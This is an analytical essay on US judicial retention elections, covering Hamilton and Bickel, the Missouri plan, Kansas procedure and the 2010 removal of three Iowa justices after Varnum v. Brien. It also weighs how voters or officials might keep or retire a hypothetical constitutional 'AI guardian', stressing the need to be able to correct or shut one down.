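# Judicial retention elections and popular votes to keep or retire an AI guardian

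## Constitutional courts, AI guardians and the problem of removing them

In November 2010, Iowa voters removed three of the seven justices on their state supreme court, which had ruled unanimously the year before that same-sex couples could marry. Vestal (2019) reports in *Vindication* that the three justices averaged 45.5 percent of the vote, and that no justice of that court had lost a retention vote since Iowa adopted the system in 1962.

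In about twenty US states, including Iowa, supreme court justices keep their seats through retention elections, in which a sitting justice faces no opponent and voters answer yes or no to another term. The Iowa result raises the general question of who should be able to remove an official whose job is to say no to majorities.

An AI guardian is a still hypothetical AI system with authority to enforce constitutional rules, such as rights or term limits, against officials and majorities. The public could vote to keep or retire it, much as Iowans voted on their justices. Decades of retention elections provide evidence about judges, but for AI guardians there are only arguments, some formal models and what researchers know about present AI systems.

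### Hamilton's case for permanent tenure

Judicial review is a court's power to set aside laws or official acts that break the constitution. American courts trace it to *Marbury v. Madison*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1803. The Iowa Supreme Court quoted that case in its 2009 marriage ruling, *Varnum v. Brien*, and wrote that a statute that conflicts with the constitution is void even if popular opinion strongly supports it. The justices also quoted a 1943 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who held that guarantees such as equal protection exist to put certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities and officials". Guarding rights and constitutional limits against what a current majority wants is called counter-majoritarian protection. A court that provides it will sooner or later annoy a majority, so it matters a great deal whether that majority can dismiss the judges.

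Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 78* (1788) that nobody should have the power to decide periodically whether a judge stays in office. He published the essay while the American states were deciding whether to ratify the federal Constitution, which let federal judges serve "during good behaviour". In practice, this means for life unless they commit misconduct.

The Constitution forbids Congress to pass certain kinds of law, such as ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal when committed. Hamilton argued that the courts must declare such a law void if Congress passes one anyway, because Congress is a poor judge of its own powers. He denied that this puts judges above legislators. In his view, the people wrote their will into the Constitution and chose legislators as agents to act within it, so a statute that exceeds those limits has no authority. A judge who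 strikes it down is putting the people's will ahead of their agents' will.

Hamilton argued against having voters review judges from time to time because he thought the people were sometimes the danger. He wrote of "ill humours" that spread through the public and lead to the oppression of the smaller party until better information dispels them. In his view, the people may change their constitution whenever they like, but only by a formal and solemn act. Until then it binds them too, and nobody may break it because of a temporary mood among most voters. Hamilton admitted that judges would need unusual courage to act as "faithful guardians of the constitution" when the majority itself had prompted the violation.

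He did not expect that courage from anyone who needed reappointment. If the president or the legislature held the power to reappoint, judges would try to please that branch. If the two shared it, judges would avoid offending either. If the people held it, or electors they chose for the purpose, judges would show "too great a disposition to consult popularity". He also had a practical reason, which he gave much less weight. He thought that few lawyers knew enough law to judge well, and that those few would not give up a lucrative practice for a temporary post.

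Hamilton's claim about popularity is a prediction about how people behave in office, and the only evidence he gave for it was his general view of human nature. It can be tested, because many states later did what he warned against.

His case also assumes that permanent tenure is safe because courts are weak. The executive commands the army and the legislature controls the money, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the executive's help even to carry out their decisions. He thought an isolated court could occasionally oppress an individual but could never threaten the liberty of the people as a whole. Without that weakness, the argument for permanent tenure loses much of its support.

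### Bickel's objection

The best-known statement of the opposing worry, that unelected judges can overrule elected lawmakers, came from the Yale law professor Alexander Bickel in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). Bickel named this problem the counter-majoritarian difficulty, and called judicial review a "counter-majoritarian force" and a "deviant institution" in a democracy. Friedman and Lemos quote and then dispute these passages in *Dysfunction, Deference, and Judicial Review*.

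Bickel thought it obscured the facts to reply that judges enforce the will of the people as the constitution records it. He argued that "the people" who ratified a constitution are an abstraction, and that a court that strikes down a statute defeats the representatives of people alive now. In a passage that The American Prospect (2005) reprinted, he wrote that the court exercises control "not in behalf of the prevailing majority, but against it".

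Bickel knew that democracies employ many unelected officials, including generals and central bankers. These did not trouble him much, because they mostly answer to someone who faces the voters, and so indirectly to a majority. Judges with life tenure answer to no such person, so his complaint concerns removal at least as much as selection. He wanted to find a role for judges that would justify the power they already had, without abolishing judicial review or having judges follow opinion polls.

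Legal scholars spent the following decades on the problem, and Friedman (2002), in *The Birth of an Academic Obsession*, described the conflict between judicial review and democracy as the central obsession of constitutional theory. Some regret this focus, and Chemerinsky, in *It's Alexander Bickel's fault*, calls the attempt to reconcile the two misguided and impossible. Barry Friedman, writing on SCOTUSblog in 2012, noted that Bickel had disowned his book's core argument by the end of his career.

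The most damaging criticism disputes Bickel's factual assumption that elected branches are decent stand-ins for the majority. Friedman and Lemos give many reasons to doubt it. Wyoming, with about 580,000 people, has as many US senators as California, with about 39.5 million. Between 1968 and 2016, there were 146 cases in which a party controlled a state senate without having won the most votes, and 121 in state lower houses. Legislators are also more polarised than the people who elect them. A court that strikes down a statute may therefore not be thwarting a majority.

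This weakens Bickel's description of ordinary judicial review, but it does less to settle who should control a judge's tenure. In a retention election, voters decide directly, and in Iowa most of those who answered the retention question voted no. If anything, the evidence that legislatures distort public opinion gives someone with Bickel's worry a reason to prefer a direct vote on the judge over removal by politicians. A direct vote gives judges the connection to the majority that Bickel found missing, but it also makes them depend on popularity, as Hamilton feared.

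### What an AI guardian would be

An AI guardian could, for example, enforce the Twenty-second Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. No name would go on the presidential ballot until the system had confirmed that the person was eligible. If a popular president in a second term filed to run again, the system would compare the filing with the amendment and withhold confirmation, regardless of the polls or any pressure on the election office.

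That system would be an AI guardian because it would have the authority to block. An AI tool that drafted a memo for a human official on eligibility would not be one, since the official could ignore the memo.

The third-term rule is well suited to automation because applying it is mostly counting. Equal protection, the clause at issue in Iowa, needs far more judgment. But even the Twenty-second Amendment has complications. A vice president who takes over and serves more than two years of someone else's term can be elected president only once afterwards, instead of twice. If a guardian misapplied this provision and barred a lawful candidate, it would also wrong everyone who had planned to vote for that candidate.

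Hamilton's reasons for thinking permanent tenure harmless also do not apply to such a guardian, because it would not be as weak as a court. A court that rules against a third term depends on election officials to obey. The imagined system controls the ballot directly and needs nobody's cooperation, so it has a small share of the force that Hamilton said judges lack.

Nobody has built an AI guardian, and no government has given an AI system this kind of authority over its constitution. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is a preprint about giving a bounded governing role to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Rost finds no established literature on the subject and draws on related ones, treating the role as an extreme case of the delegation democracies already make to central banks and constitutional courts. In Rost's account, such delegation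 works because whoever hands over the power can watch how the institution uses it, judge the results and take the power back. All three become doubtful if the institution understands the public far better than the public understands it.

The third-term guardian does not need to be a superintelligence, so Rost's gloomier conclusions may not apply to it. But Rost's requirement that people be able to correct or shut down a governing AI does apply. Rost argues that a legal right to do so is insufficient unless the technology guarantees it. AI safety researchers call the relevant property corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to accept correction, replacement or shutdown by those entitled to order it. The issue hardly comes up with judges, because a justice who loses a retention election has no practical way of staying on the bench.

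### Weights, versions and specifications

Removing a judge means a particular person leaves office. Knowing what an AI model consists of helps clarify what removing an AI guardian could mean.

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces the kind of output its developer wants. When the model runs, a computer combines the weights with the input to calculate a response. Anyone who has the file can copy it. Identical copies behave alike given the same inputs and settings, so a thousand copies of a guardian in a thousand election offices would be much more like one official than a thousand clerks. Further training changes the weights and produces a new version, which may keep the old name but decide some cases differently.

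The specification is the written text of values and rules that the developer trains the model to follow. Unlike a constitution, which a judge reads and applies, it works mostly by shaping the model's training. The model can depart from the text in situations that the training did not cover well, and two versions trained on the same specification can differ. Because the text and the model's weights are separate, a change to either could change what the guardian does.

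Private developers currently write the specifications of the most capable models. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, objects that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and revises the rules for its use without asking anyone. Stanger is arguing for an alternative run by libraries and other civic bodies, and some of the rhetoric is heated ("benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship"), but the description of who writes the rules is hard to dispute. A government that wanted an AI guardian soon would probably have to start from a company's model. If the company could still update that model afterwards, it would have influence over the guardian that no constitution had given it.

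Stanger draws a comparison with the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking and rewrote its speech rules without consulting or warning the board, which kept its members and budget. An AI guardian could be sidelined in the same way, without anyone changing its weights, if someone else controlled its instructions or which cases it saw.

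### Three kinds of tenure

An AI guardian could serve permanently, until officials withdrew it, or until voters did. Each arrangement has a counterpart in Hamilton's essay, but all three change when the guardian is a file of weights instead of a person.

Permanent tenure would best protect the third-term rule, provided the guardian applied it correctly, because the president could neither dismiss the system nor wait for a vacancy. But a judge's life term ends at death, and an AI's weights do not age. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that once AI systems can do everything a human can, error correction could preserve a detailed statement of values without loss, and copies in many places could survive any local accident. An institution worried about gradual change could also restart a system from its original version whenever a hard case came up. The paper claims only that this would be feasible,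 and leaves open whether anyone would choose it. If an institution did, permanent tenure could last much longer than it could in 1788, and a guardian that misread the rule about vice presidents would go on misreading it. This raises the danger of lock-in, in which rules or values become so fixed that later generations can no longer change them.

Removal by officials would restore the line of responsibility that Bickel wanted, since the officials answer to voters. But in the third-term case, the president who wants the guardian gone may control the agency that can switch it off, or lead the party that can. Hamilton feared that judges would change their rulings to please whoever reappointed them. Officials in charge of an AI guardian would not need that kind of influence, because they could replace the version that withheld confirmation with one that granted it.

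The power to renew could also go to a body outside government. Stanger describes a small AI system that looks after a county historical society's records under a three-year charter and retires on schedule unless the society's board votes to keep it. An Iowa justice's term also runs out unless it is renewed, but the whole electorate decides.

Letting voters remove the guardian takes that power away from the president and gives it to the public, most of whom have no personal stake in escaping a term limit. Voters would also be wronged if the guardian kept a lawful candidate off the ballot, so they have a fair claim to some remedy. However, a president popular enough to try for a third term may have majority support for the attempt. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. If a keep-or-retire vote needed only a simple majority,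 voters could remove the guardian enforcing the term limit without the broader support needed to repeal the limit.

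## How a judicial retention election works, from nomination to vacancy

Some American states have let voters remove judges by a simple majority since the 1930s. The lawyers who designed the system wanted judges out of electoral politics, and they kept a popular vote mainly as a safeguard against bad appointments.

### Kales, Pendergast and the Missouri plan

In the early twentieth century, most states chose their judges in contested elections, often with party labels. Albert Kales, who taught law at Northwestern University, thought these elections gave voters much less control than they seemed to. In *Unpopular Government in the United States* (1914), he argued that ballots had grown so long that most voters knew nothing about most of the candidates, so the party managers who did know them decided who ran. In his view, party bosses in effect appointed the judges, and nobody could hold the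 bosses responsible for their choices.

Kales proposed that voters elect a chief justice, who would appoint the other judges with the help of a list from a council of judges. Each judge would later run without an opponent, and voters would decide only whether to keep that judge. Voters who cannot compare several unknown lawyers might still recognise a sitting judge who has turned out badly. The American Judicature Society, a reform group founded in 1913, promoted variations on this plan for decades, and later versions had the governor appoint the judges.

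California adopted unopposed votes on judges in 1934, but without a commission to draw up a shortlist, which Missouri later added. In the 1930s Tom Pendergast's Democratic machine in Kansas City strongly influenced nominations, and a judge who crossed it risked losing the party's backing. Pendergast went to prison for tax evasion in 1939, and the next year Missouri voters approved a new system that citizens had put on the ballot by petition. Under this system, known as merit selection or the Missouri plan, a commission would nominate candidates, the governor would appoint one of them, and voters would later decide whether the judge stayed.

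The reformers hoped to free judges from campaigning and fundraising while leaving voters a way to remove unfit ones. But voters may vote no for any reason, including a single ruling they dislike.

Paul Wilson's career suggests how much an opponent can matter. According to KBIA's *Mid-Missouri voters retain Supreme Court justice, appellate judges* (2026), Governor Jay Nixon appointed him as a trial judge in Cole County in January 2010, and Wilson lost the seat that November in a partisan election, the method most Missouri counties still use for trial judges. Nixon appointed him to the state supreme court in 2012. Voters retained him in 2014 and again in 2026, with 62.8 percent of the vote. The comparison is rough because only one county voted in the race he lost, while the whole state voted in the two he won.

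Other states often adopted the plan after a scandal. In Kansas, Governor Fred Hall lost his party's primary in 1956. Shortly before his term ended, the chief justice resigned and Hall resigned too. The lieutenant governor became governor for eleven days and appointed Hall to the supreme court. Kansans voted for merit selection in 1958. Iowa and Nebraska followed in 1962, Oklahoma in 1967 after a bribery scandal on its supreme court, and Florida in 1976.

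Voters have often rejected politicians' attempts to change the system. In 2012, voters in Arizona, Florida and Missouri refused to move away from merit selection, according to *Testimony on Judicial Selection in Kansas*. In August 2026, Kansans rejected a Republican proposal for direct election of supreme court justices by 61 to 39 percent. *A Ballot Measure's Defeat, and New Judicial Appointments, Foil Kansas Conservatives* (Nichanian, 2026) reports that many people saw that vote as a proxy for the fight over abortion, so the result only partly reflects voters' views on how Kansas picks judges. Oklahoma voters rejected changes to their state's nominating commission in November, according to Oklahoma Voice's *General election voter turnout declines in Oklahoma* (2026).

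### A seat on the Kansas Supreme Court

When a seat on the Kansas Supreme Court falls vacant, a nominating commission of five lawyers and four non-lawyers looks for candidates. The state's lawyers choose the five lawyer members, a chair and one from each of the four congressional districts (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Judicial Selection*, 2023). The governor appoints the non-lawyers. *Testimony on Judicial Selection in Kansas* counts 26 jurisdictions where lawyers hold a majority on the commission, although only 15 states require it.

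The commission names the candidates it is considering and interviews them in public. It has 60 days to send three names to the governor, who then has 60 days to appoint one of them, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Filling a vacancy on the Kansas Supreme Court*. Under the state constitution, as published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, the chief justice makes the choice if the governor misses the deadline, so a governor who dislikes all three cannot get someone else by waiting.

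A new justice serves an initial term that runs until the January after the first general election held once the justice has completed twelve months in office. Eric Rosen joined the court in 2005 and had not completed twelve months by the November 2006 election, so his first retention vote came in 2008. A justice can therefore serve almost three years before facing voters.

A justice who wants to stay files a declaration before the election. The ballot lists the justice's name without a party label. If more people vote yes than no, the justice gets a six-year term and faces the same vote when it ends. Justices can serve any number of terms, but State Court Report's *Kansas* notes that they cannot win another after the age of 75.

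Rosen received 70 percent of the vote in 2008. In 2014 Governor Sam Brownback campaigned against him, and Rosen's share fell to 52.7 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *State supreme court retention election results, 1990-present*. It rose to 69.9 percent in 2020, and he kept his seat again in 2026.

### Who replaces a judge after a no vote

If a majority in Kansas votes no, the justice stays until January, when the seat becomes vacant and the commission starts the nomination process again. Voters have removed the justice without choosing a successor.

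In November 2026, Kansans voted on Rosen and on Larkin Walsh, a justice appointed in 2025 by Democratic Governor Laura Kelly. The next governor would fill any vacancy, according to KCUR's *Kansas judge retention elections* (2026), and Kansans were electing that governor on the same day. Democrat Cindy Holscher beat Republican Ty Masterson by about 11,100 votes out of 1.12 million, according to KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits*. A conservative who voted against Rosen could not have known which candidate would appoint his replacement. If Rosen had lost, Holscher would have made the appointment from three names supplied by the same commission.

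This gives a court some protection from a majority that wants a particular ruling reversed, because voters can remove the judge who wrote it but cannot directly install someone who has promised to overturn it. Not knowing who the successor will be also gives cautious voters a reason to keep a judge they only mildly dislike. But the governor and the commission may gain more from a successful removal campaign than the voters who supported it. Voters deciding whether to keep or retire an AI guardian would face the same uncertainty about its successor unless the ballot named the replacement.

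### Other routes to the bench and other thresholds

Retention votes can follow quite different methods of appointment.

| Jurisdiction | First route to the top court | Full term | Needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Governor picks from a commission's three names | 6 years | More yes than no votes |
| Missouri | Governor picks from a commission's three names | 12 years | More yes than no votes |
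| California | Governor nominates, a commission confirms | 12 years | More yes than no votes |
| Pennsylvania | Partisan election | 10 years | More yes than no votes |
| Illinois | Partisan election | 10 years | 60 percent yes |
| New Mexico | Governor appoints from a list, then a partisan election | 8 years | 57 percent yes |
| Japan | Cabinet chooses | Review after about 10 years | No majority for dismissal |

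Pennsylvania's justices first win their seats as party candidates, so voters can easily find out a justice's party even though the retention question doesn't list it. In 2025, the three Democrats up for retention there each received at least 64 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *An early look at state supreme court retention elections this year* (2026).

Because California justices serve long terms, they may not face the voters until a decade after an unpopular ruling. In Kansas, the wait is at most about six years. California justices sometimes face two votes closer together, because an appointee who arrives in the middle of a predecessor's term first stands for only the remainder of that term.

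Illinois sets a higher threshold for retention, 60 percent of the vote. Thomas Kilbride, a Democratic justice, won 65.9 percent in 2010 but only 56.5 percent in 2020, and he lost his seat. Six Kansas justices had kept their seats with smaller shares than that in 2014 and 2016. Ballotpedia's results since 1990 include about forty cases outside Illinois in which a supreme court justice was retained with less than 60 percent. Kilbride's former colleagues on the court appointed his temporary replacement, which is another way to fill a vacancy without an election.

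Requiring more than 50 percent of the vote usually protects whatever is already in place. In Illinois the requirement works against the sitting judge, because just over 40 percent of those voting can remove a justice whom nearly 60 percent want to keep. This is an odd rule for an official who is supposed to resist majorities, since it lets some minorities remove the judge as well.

Ballotpedia lists Illinois as the only exception to the 50 percent rule, but New Mexico's constitution requires 57 percent. The difference has not yet mattered there, since the lowest result Ballotpedia lists for a New Mexico justice is 66.1 percent, in 1996.

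Under Article 79 of Japan's 1947 constitution, voters review each new Supreme Court judge at the next general election for the lower house, and again at the first such election after ten years. Judges must retire at 70 and most join the court in their sixties, so few reach a second review. Voters mark a cross against any judge they want to dismiss. They cannot mark approval, and a blank counts in the judge's favour. The Supreme Court upheld this method in 1952 because it regarded the review as a kind of recall, in which only votes from people who actively want a judge dismissed should count towards dismissal.

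How blank votes are counted can change the result. American retention elections leave out voters who skip the question, and the share who skip it is called roll-off. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 30 want to remove a judge, 25 want to keep the judge, and 45 have no opinion and leave the question blank. Under the usual American rule, the judge loses with 25 yes votes out of 55. Under the Japanese rule, the judge stays because only 30 of the 100 voters marked a cross against the judge.

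Japanese voters have never dismissed a judge since the first review in 1949. The highest vote for dismissal was about 15 percent, against Takeso Shimoda in 1972. Because a blank ballot counts as a vote to keep the judge, dismissal is extremely unlikely unless most voters have heard of the judge and object strongly.

### How often justices lose

As of January 2026, Ballotpedia had counted nine state supreme court justices who lost retention elections since 1990. Justices have won 98 percent of these elections, and the average yes share was 71.5 percent. Incumbents in all types of state supreme court election won 92 percent of the time between 2008 and 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State supreme court elections, 2026*. The periods differ, but because the 92 percent figure includes retention elections, the gap between retention elections and contested races is probably larger than six points.

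Three of the nine were the Iowa justices who lost in 2010. The others lost one at a time, in Wyoming in 1992, Nebraska and Tennessee in 1996, Pennsylvania in 2005, Illinois in 2020 and Oklahoma in 2024. The Oklahoma justice, Yvonne Kauger, lost by fewer than 7,000 votes out of 1.44 million. The starting date makes removals look slightly rarer than they are, because it leaves out 1986, when California voters removed three justices at once, including Chief Justice Rose Bird.

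The results of the November 2026 retention votes do not clearly depart from earlier ones. Justices kept their seats in Alaska, Kansas, Missouri, Oklahoma and Utah (Burness, 2026, *How the Blue Wave Powered Liberal Judges in Supreme Court Elections*). In Utah, Jill Pohlman had close to 80 percent in early returns despite Republican opposition (Gehrke, 2026, *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman*). Florida kept Carlos Muñiz with 57.7 percent, down from 64.5 percent in 2020, and no Florida judge has ever lost a retention vote (Florida Trib, 2026, *Supreme Court Justice Carlos Muñiz, 22 district court judges all remain*).

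Arizona voters removed three judges, all from lower courts. Ballotpedia had expected supreme court retention votes in fourteen states in 2026, and seven of those states, including Arizona, removed no justices. The total number of supreme court defeats therefore remains nine unless one of the other seven states removed a justice. The average can hardly have changed much, because it covers nearly 600 results since 1990. Even thirty new results averaging 60 percent would lower it by only about half a point.

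Margins are shrinking in some places, though. Arizona justices typically receive about 73 percent, but neither of the two on the ballot in 2024 reached 60. In Cook County, Illinois, all 61 trial judges on the 2026 ballot won, but a record 19 of them got less than 70 percent (Herzog, 2026, *Every Cook County circuit judge wins retention, but voter scrutiny is growing*). Utah's Pohlman and Missouri's Wilson did about as well as justices in their states usually do.

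The lower-court results are also mixed on whether voters remove unfit judges, as the reformers hoped they would. The only Utah judge trailing in early returns in 2026 had received a negative official evaluation. But in Nebraska, District Judge Cindy Volkmer had 75 percent of the vote in the count reported in Wendling's *48 Nebraska judges all leading up-or-down votes to stay in office*, though only 38.5 percent of lawyers polled wanted to keep her. Arizona appeals judge Anni Hill Foster lost with 49.8 percent after opposition from both sides that had little to do with competence. Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona judge ousters spur push for judicial election reform* (2026) describes a Republican group that objected to two of her election rulings and progressive groups that objected to her earlier work as the governor's lawyer.

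### Why rare defeat does not show independence

A 98 percent success rate doesn't prove that judges can rule as they like, because they may have adjusted their rulings beforehand to avoid trouble with voters. Officials pander when they choose the popular decision over the one they believe is right in order to stay in office. Judges who all pandered successfully would never lose a vote, but judges who ignored public opinion might not lose one either, if voters respected their rulings or never heard about them.

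Some judges who expect to lose can retire before the vote, so they are not counted among the defeats. Politicians also have other ways to change a court. Before Pohlman's comfortable win, Utah Republicans had added two seats to the supreme court to make it more conservative, as Burness notes.

The average is also a poor measure of the risk a judge faces in a controversial case, because most retention votes involve no organised opposition. Rosen's share fell by 17 points between 2008 and 2014, then rose by the same amount by 2020. A judge deciding whether to strike down a popular law would want to know the chance of defeat after that kind of ruling, in a year when someone pays for an opposing campaign.

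None of this proves that judges are afraid, because defeat rates would also be low if commissions chose good judges and voters were content with them. Hamilton's prediction was about what judges do while in office, so it has to be tested against their rulings.

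## Iowa, 2010 to 2016: three justices removed over one ruling

Before 2010, Iowa's judges had little reason to worry about retention votes. Only four judges at any level had lost in more than 1,300 votes since the 1960s, according to The Gazette's *Top stories of the 2010s* (2019). The supreme court then issued its marriage ruling, and most Iowans who had an opinion on it disliked it.

### The marriage case

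*Varnum v. Brien* began in 2005, when six same-sex couples sued because the Polk County recorder, Timothy Brien, had refused them marriage licences. A 1998 state law allowed marriage only between a man and a woman. District Judge Robert Hanson ruled for the couples in 2007, and the county appealed. On April 3, 2009, all seven supreme court justices sided with the couples in an opinion by Justice Mark Cady.

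The justices relied on a clause of the Iowa constitution that forbids the legislature to give any class of citizens privileges that do not belong to all citizens on the same terms. Under that clause, a law must treat people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter to its purpose. The county argued that same-sex couples were different because they could not "procreate naturally". The court replied that marriage law has wider purposes, such as giving children a stable home and letting partners make medical decisions for each other, and that same-sex couples were in the same position as other couples for those purposes.

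The county also claimed that the law did not single out gay people, since a gay man was as free as any other man to marry a woman. The justices answered that this freedom was no right at all, because gay people could use it only by ignoring their sexual orientation.

The justices then had to decide how strong the county's reasons needed to be. Courts uphold most laws if the legislature could have had any plausible reason for them, but they require more when a law burdens a group that ordinary politics may not protect. In *Letter from Iowa*, Pettys (2011) describes the four findings that led the court to require more here: gay people had suffered a long history of discrimination, their orientation had no bearing on what they could contribute to society, it was highly resistant to change, and they lacked the political power to overcome the prejudice against them. The county therefore had to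 show that the ban was substantially related to an important government objective, a test called intermediate scrutiny.

The court found none of the county's five justifications for banning same-sex marriage sufficient. The argument for preserving the traditional idea of marriage was circular, because the case was about whether that tradition was constitutional. The court agreed that protecting children was important, but the law let child abusers and violent felons marry while excluding many couples who would never raise a child. The court saw no reason to think that the ban led gay people to have children in heterosexual relationships, or that it made other people's marriages more stable. It also rejected the argument that the ban saved the state money.

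Pettys, a law professor at the University of Iowa, considers this reasoning conventional. He concludes that the three justices broke no professional norm and lost their seats because many citizens objected to the result. He seems right about the reasoning, but the result was contestable, since courts in Maryland, New York and Washington had upheld similar bans in the previous few years.

### Why opponents turned to the retention vote

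Opponents called for a constitutional amendment on the day of the ruling in April 2009. The Iowa legislature must approve an amendment both before and after a general election, then put it to the voters. The second legislative vote could not take place before 2011, and the Democrats who controlled the legislature blocked the first vote.

Voters can also call a constitutional convention, but the question appears on the ballot only once every ten years. It appeared in November 2010, and Iowans rejected a convention by two to one in the same election in which they removed the justices. Nobody had campaigned seriously for a convention, and it could have reopened other parts of the constitution, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of same-sex marriage.

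The retention vote was much easier to use because it needed only a simple majority and no approval from the legislature, and it was just nineteen months away when the court ruled.

### A loud campaign and three quiet justices

Bob Vander Plaats, a businessman from Sioux City, ran for the Republican nomination for governor in 2010 and made opposition to *Varnum* central to his campaign. He promised to block same-sex marriages by executive order on his first day in office, which the state constitution gave governors no power to do. He lost the primary to Terry Branstad by ten points. In August he announced that he would lead a campaign against the three justices through a new group called Iowa for Freedom.

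The campaign's message went well beyond marriage. One television ad showed parents, hunters and schoolchildren saluting the flag while the narrator warned that if judges could redefine marriage, no other freedom was safe. It told viewers to flip their ballots over and vote no. Supporters carried signs that read "It's we the people, not we the courts". A group of pastors urged their congregations to vote against the justices, at some risk to their churches' tax exemptions.

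Published totals for the campaign's spending range from about $700,000 to about $1 million. The lower figure dates from just after the election and covers only two organisations, the National Organization for Marriage and the American Family Association. The same early count put spending by all groups at about $800,000. The better total is about $990,000, from Bleeding Heartland's *Smooth sailing for Iowa Supreme Court justices up for retention in 2016* (2016), which itemises the spending that six groups reported. The two largest groups spent $807,000 of that.

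Only about $11,000 of the money spent against the justices came from a group based in Iowa. Iowa for Freedom itself got all its money from the political arm of the Mississippi-based American Family Association. The justices' defenders spent about $400,000.

The justices raised no money and declined to campaign. According to University of Iowa (2012), judges who are reluctant to campaign usually fear that it would push them into taking positions that compromise their integrity or accepting money from people who may later appear before them. Chief Justice Marsha Ternus made a few public appearances shortly before the election. A week before the election, all three justices withdrew from a University of Iowa law school event because the organisers had advertised it as part of a "Vote Yes" event.

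The justices' defenders were not much help. The two main groups could not legally tell people how to vote, so they warned about the dangers of politics in the courts. A better-funded group that could legally ask for votes appeared only three weeks before the election. Its radio advertisement compared the justices to good referees who had made one bad call, which conceded their opponents' main point. Tyler Buller, then a recent law graduate, compared the arguments in 331 newspaper letters and guest columns. *Letters to the editor reflect inconsistent messages by judges' supporters* (University of Iowa, 2012) reports that he found the opponents' message much more unified.

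Albert Klumpp, who studies retention elections, said in ABA Journal's *Judging the Judges* that any campaign at all would have gained the justices at least five points and saved their seats. Ternus would have needed all five points. Klumpp may be right, but only eleven justices in the country had ever lost such a vote by then, which is a small sample for such a precise estimate.

### The result, and who took part

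In the certified count, yes votes made up about 45 percent of the total for Ternus and about 46 percent each for Michael Streit and David Baker. From the 1960s to the 1990s, the average yes share for Iowa judges had ranged from 73.7 to 84.4 percent.

Far fewer voters than usual skipped the question about the justices. Dorman (2010) reports in *Retentionageddon* that about 148,000 of the 1,133,406 people who cast ballots left it blank, a roll-off of 13 percent. More than 300,000 skipped the questions about the state's appeals judges on the same ballot. Klumpp puts normal participation in Iowa's retention votes at about 65 percent, so roll-off had usually been about 35 percent.

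The ruling may not have caused all of this, because participation could have risen everywhere that year. In *Voter Response to Salient Judicial Decisions in Retention Elections*, Harris (2019) tries to separate the ruling's effect from any wider rise by using difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Iowa after *Varnum* and subtracts the change in similar states over the same period. The comparison states also appoint their justices and then hold statewide retention votes, and the data run from 1984 to 2012.

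Harris also builds a "synthetic Iowa", a mixture of other states weighted to closely match Iowa's voting before the ruling. Any gap between the real Iowa and the synthetic one after the ruling is an estimate of the ruling's effect.

The ruling did not seem to bring more people to the polls. Turnout in 2010 was almost identical in the real and the synthetic Iowa, although newspapers had reported a record. But the share of voters who answered the retention question was 12 percentage points higher than Harris would otherwise have expected, and it was still above the comparison states' average in 2012, when another *Varnum* justice was on the ballot. The no vote rose to 54 percent in 2010, from its usual 23 to 25 percent.

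Those 12 points are a share of all eligible voters, including those who stayed at home. About half of eligible Iowans voted in 2010, and 87 percent of them answered the retention question, or roughly 43 percent of all eligible voters. Without the extra 12 points, 31 percent would have answered it, or a little over 60 percent of those who voted. That is close to what Klumpp, a quite different source, calls normal.

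The study cannot separate the effect of the ruling from that of the campaign that followed it. Iowa had never had television advertisements about a retention vote before 2010, so Harris had no earlier spending to compare. A ruling that nobody advertised against might have had a much smaller effect. The synthetic Iowa is also a poor match for participation in particular, which had often been lower in the real state than any mixture of other states could reproduce. The 12-point estimate comes from the simpler comparison with the other states' average, and it assumes that nothing else unusual in Iowa made people finish their ballots.

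Other Iowa judges also lost support in 2010, though none lost their seats. Marquette University Law School's *Iowa Vote Reflects Dissatisfaction With Both Gay Marriage and the Judiciary* (2010) estimates that about 35 percent of voters opposed the average judge below the supreme court, up from 25.7 percent in 2006. Anger about *Varnum* may explain part of that increase, and a longer trend may explain part of it too, since the no vote was only 15.6 percent in 1972.

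Judge Hanson, who had ruled for the same couples two years before the supreme court did, kept his seat with 66 percent of the vote, about the average for a lower-court judge that year. He faced only local voters, so the comparison with the justices is imperfect. But his result suggests that voters would not remove a judge for ruling in favor of same-sex marriage unless someone also told them about the ruling.

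### What the vote changed

The vote removed three of the court's seven justices, but the ruling stood. Same-sex couples continued to marry in Iowa, and the state constitution was not amended to stop them.

Iowa's justices serve eight-year terms that end in different years, so the whole court is never on the ballot at once. Which of the *Varnum* justices faced voters in 2010 depended only on the election schedule. Cady, who wrote the opinion, was not up for retention until 2016, while Baker, who had joined the court only in 2008, was on the 2010 ballot.

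| *Varnum* justice | Next retention vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Ternus | 2010 | Removed, about 45 percent yes |
| Michael Streit | 2010 | Removed, about 46 percent yes |
| David Baker | 2010 | Removed, about 46 percent yes |
| David Wiggins | 2012 | Retained, about 55 percent yes |
| Mark Cady | 2016 | Retained |
| Brent Appel | 2016 | Retained |
| Daryl Hecht | 2016 | Retained |

Because the justices' terms were staggered, opponents needed to win two elections. Three new justices could not outvote the four who remained, but if voters had also removed Wiggins in 2012, a fourth new appointee could have given the court a majority willing to overturn *Varnum*. An AI guardian that operated as a single system would not have staggered terms, so voters could replace all of it in one election.

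Branstad won the governorship in 2010 and chose the three successors. During an earlier period as governor, he had appointed Ternus and signed the marriage law that the court struck down. But he could choose only from nine names that the state's nominating commission selected from 60 applicants. Wiggins chaired the commission because the constitution gave that role to the longest-serving justice after the chief. Branstad appointed Edward Mansfield, Thomas Waterman and Bruce Zager, all registered Republicans with support from both parties.

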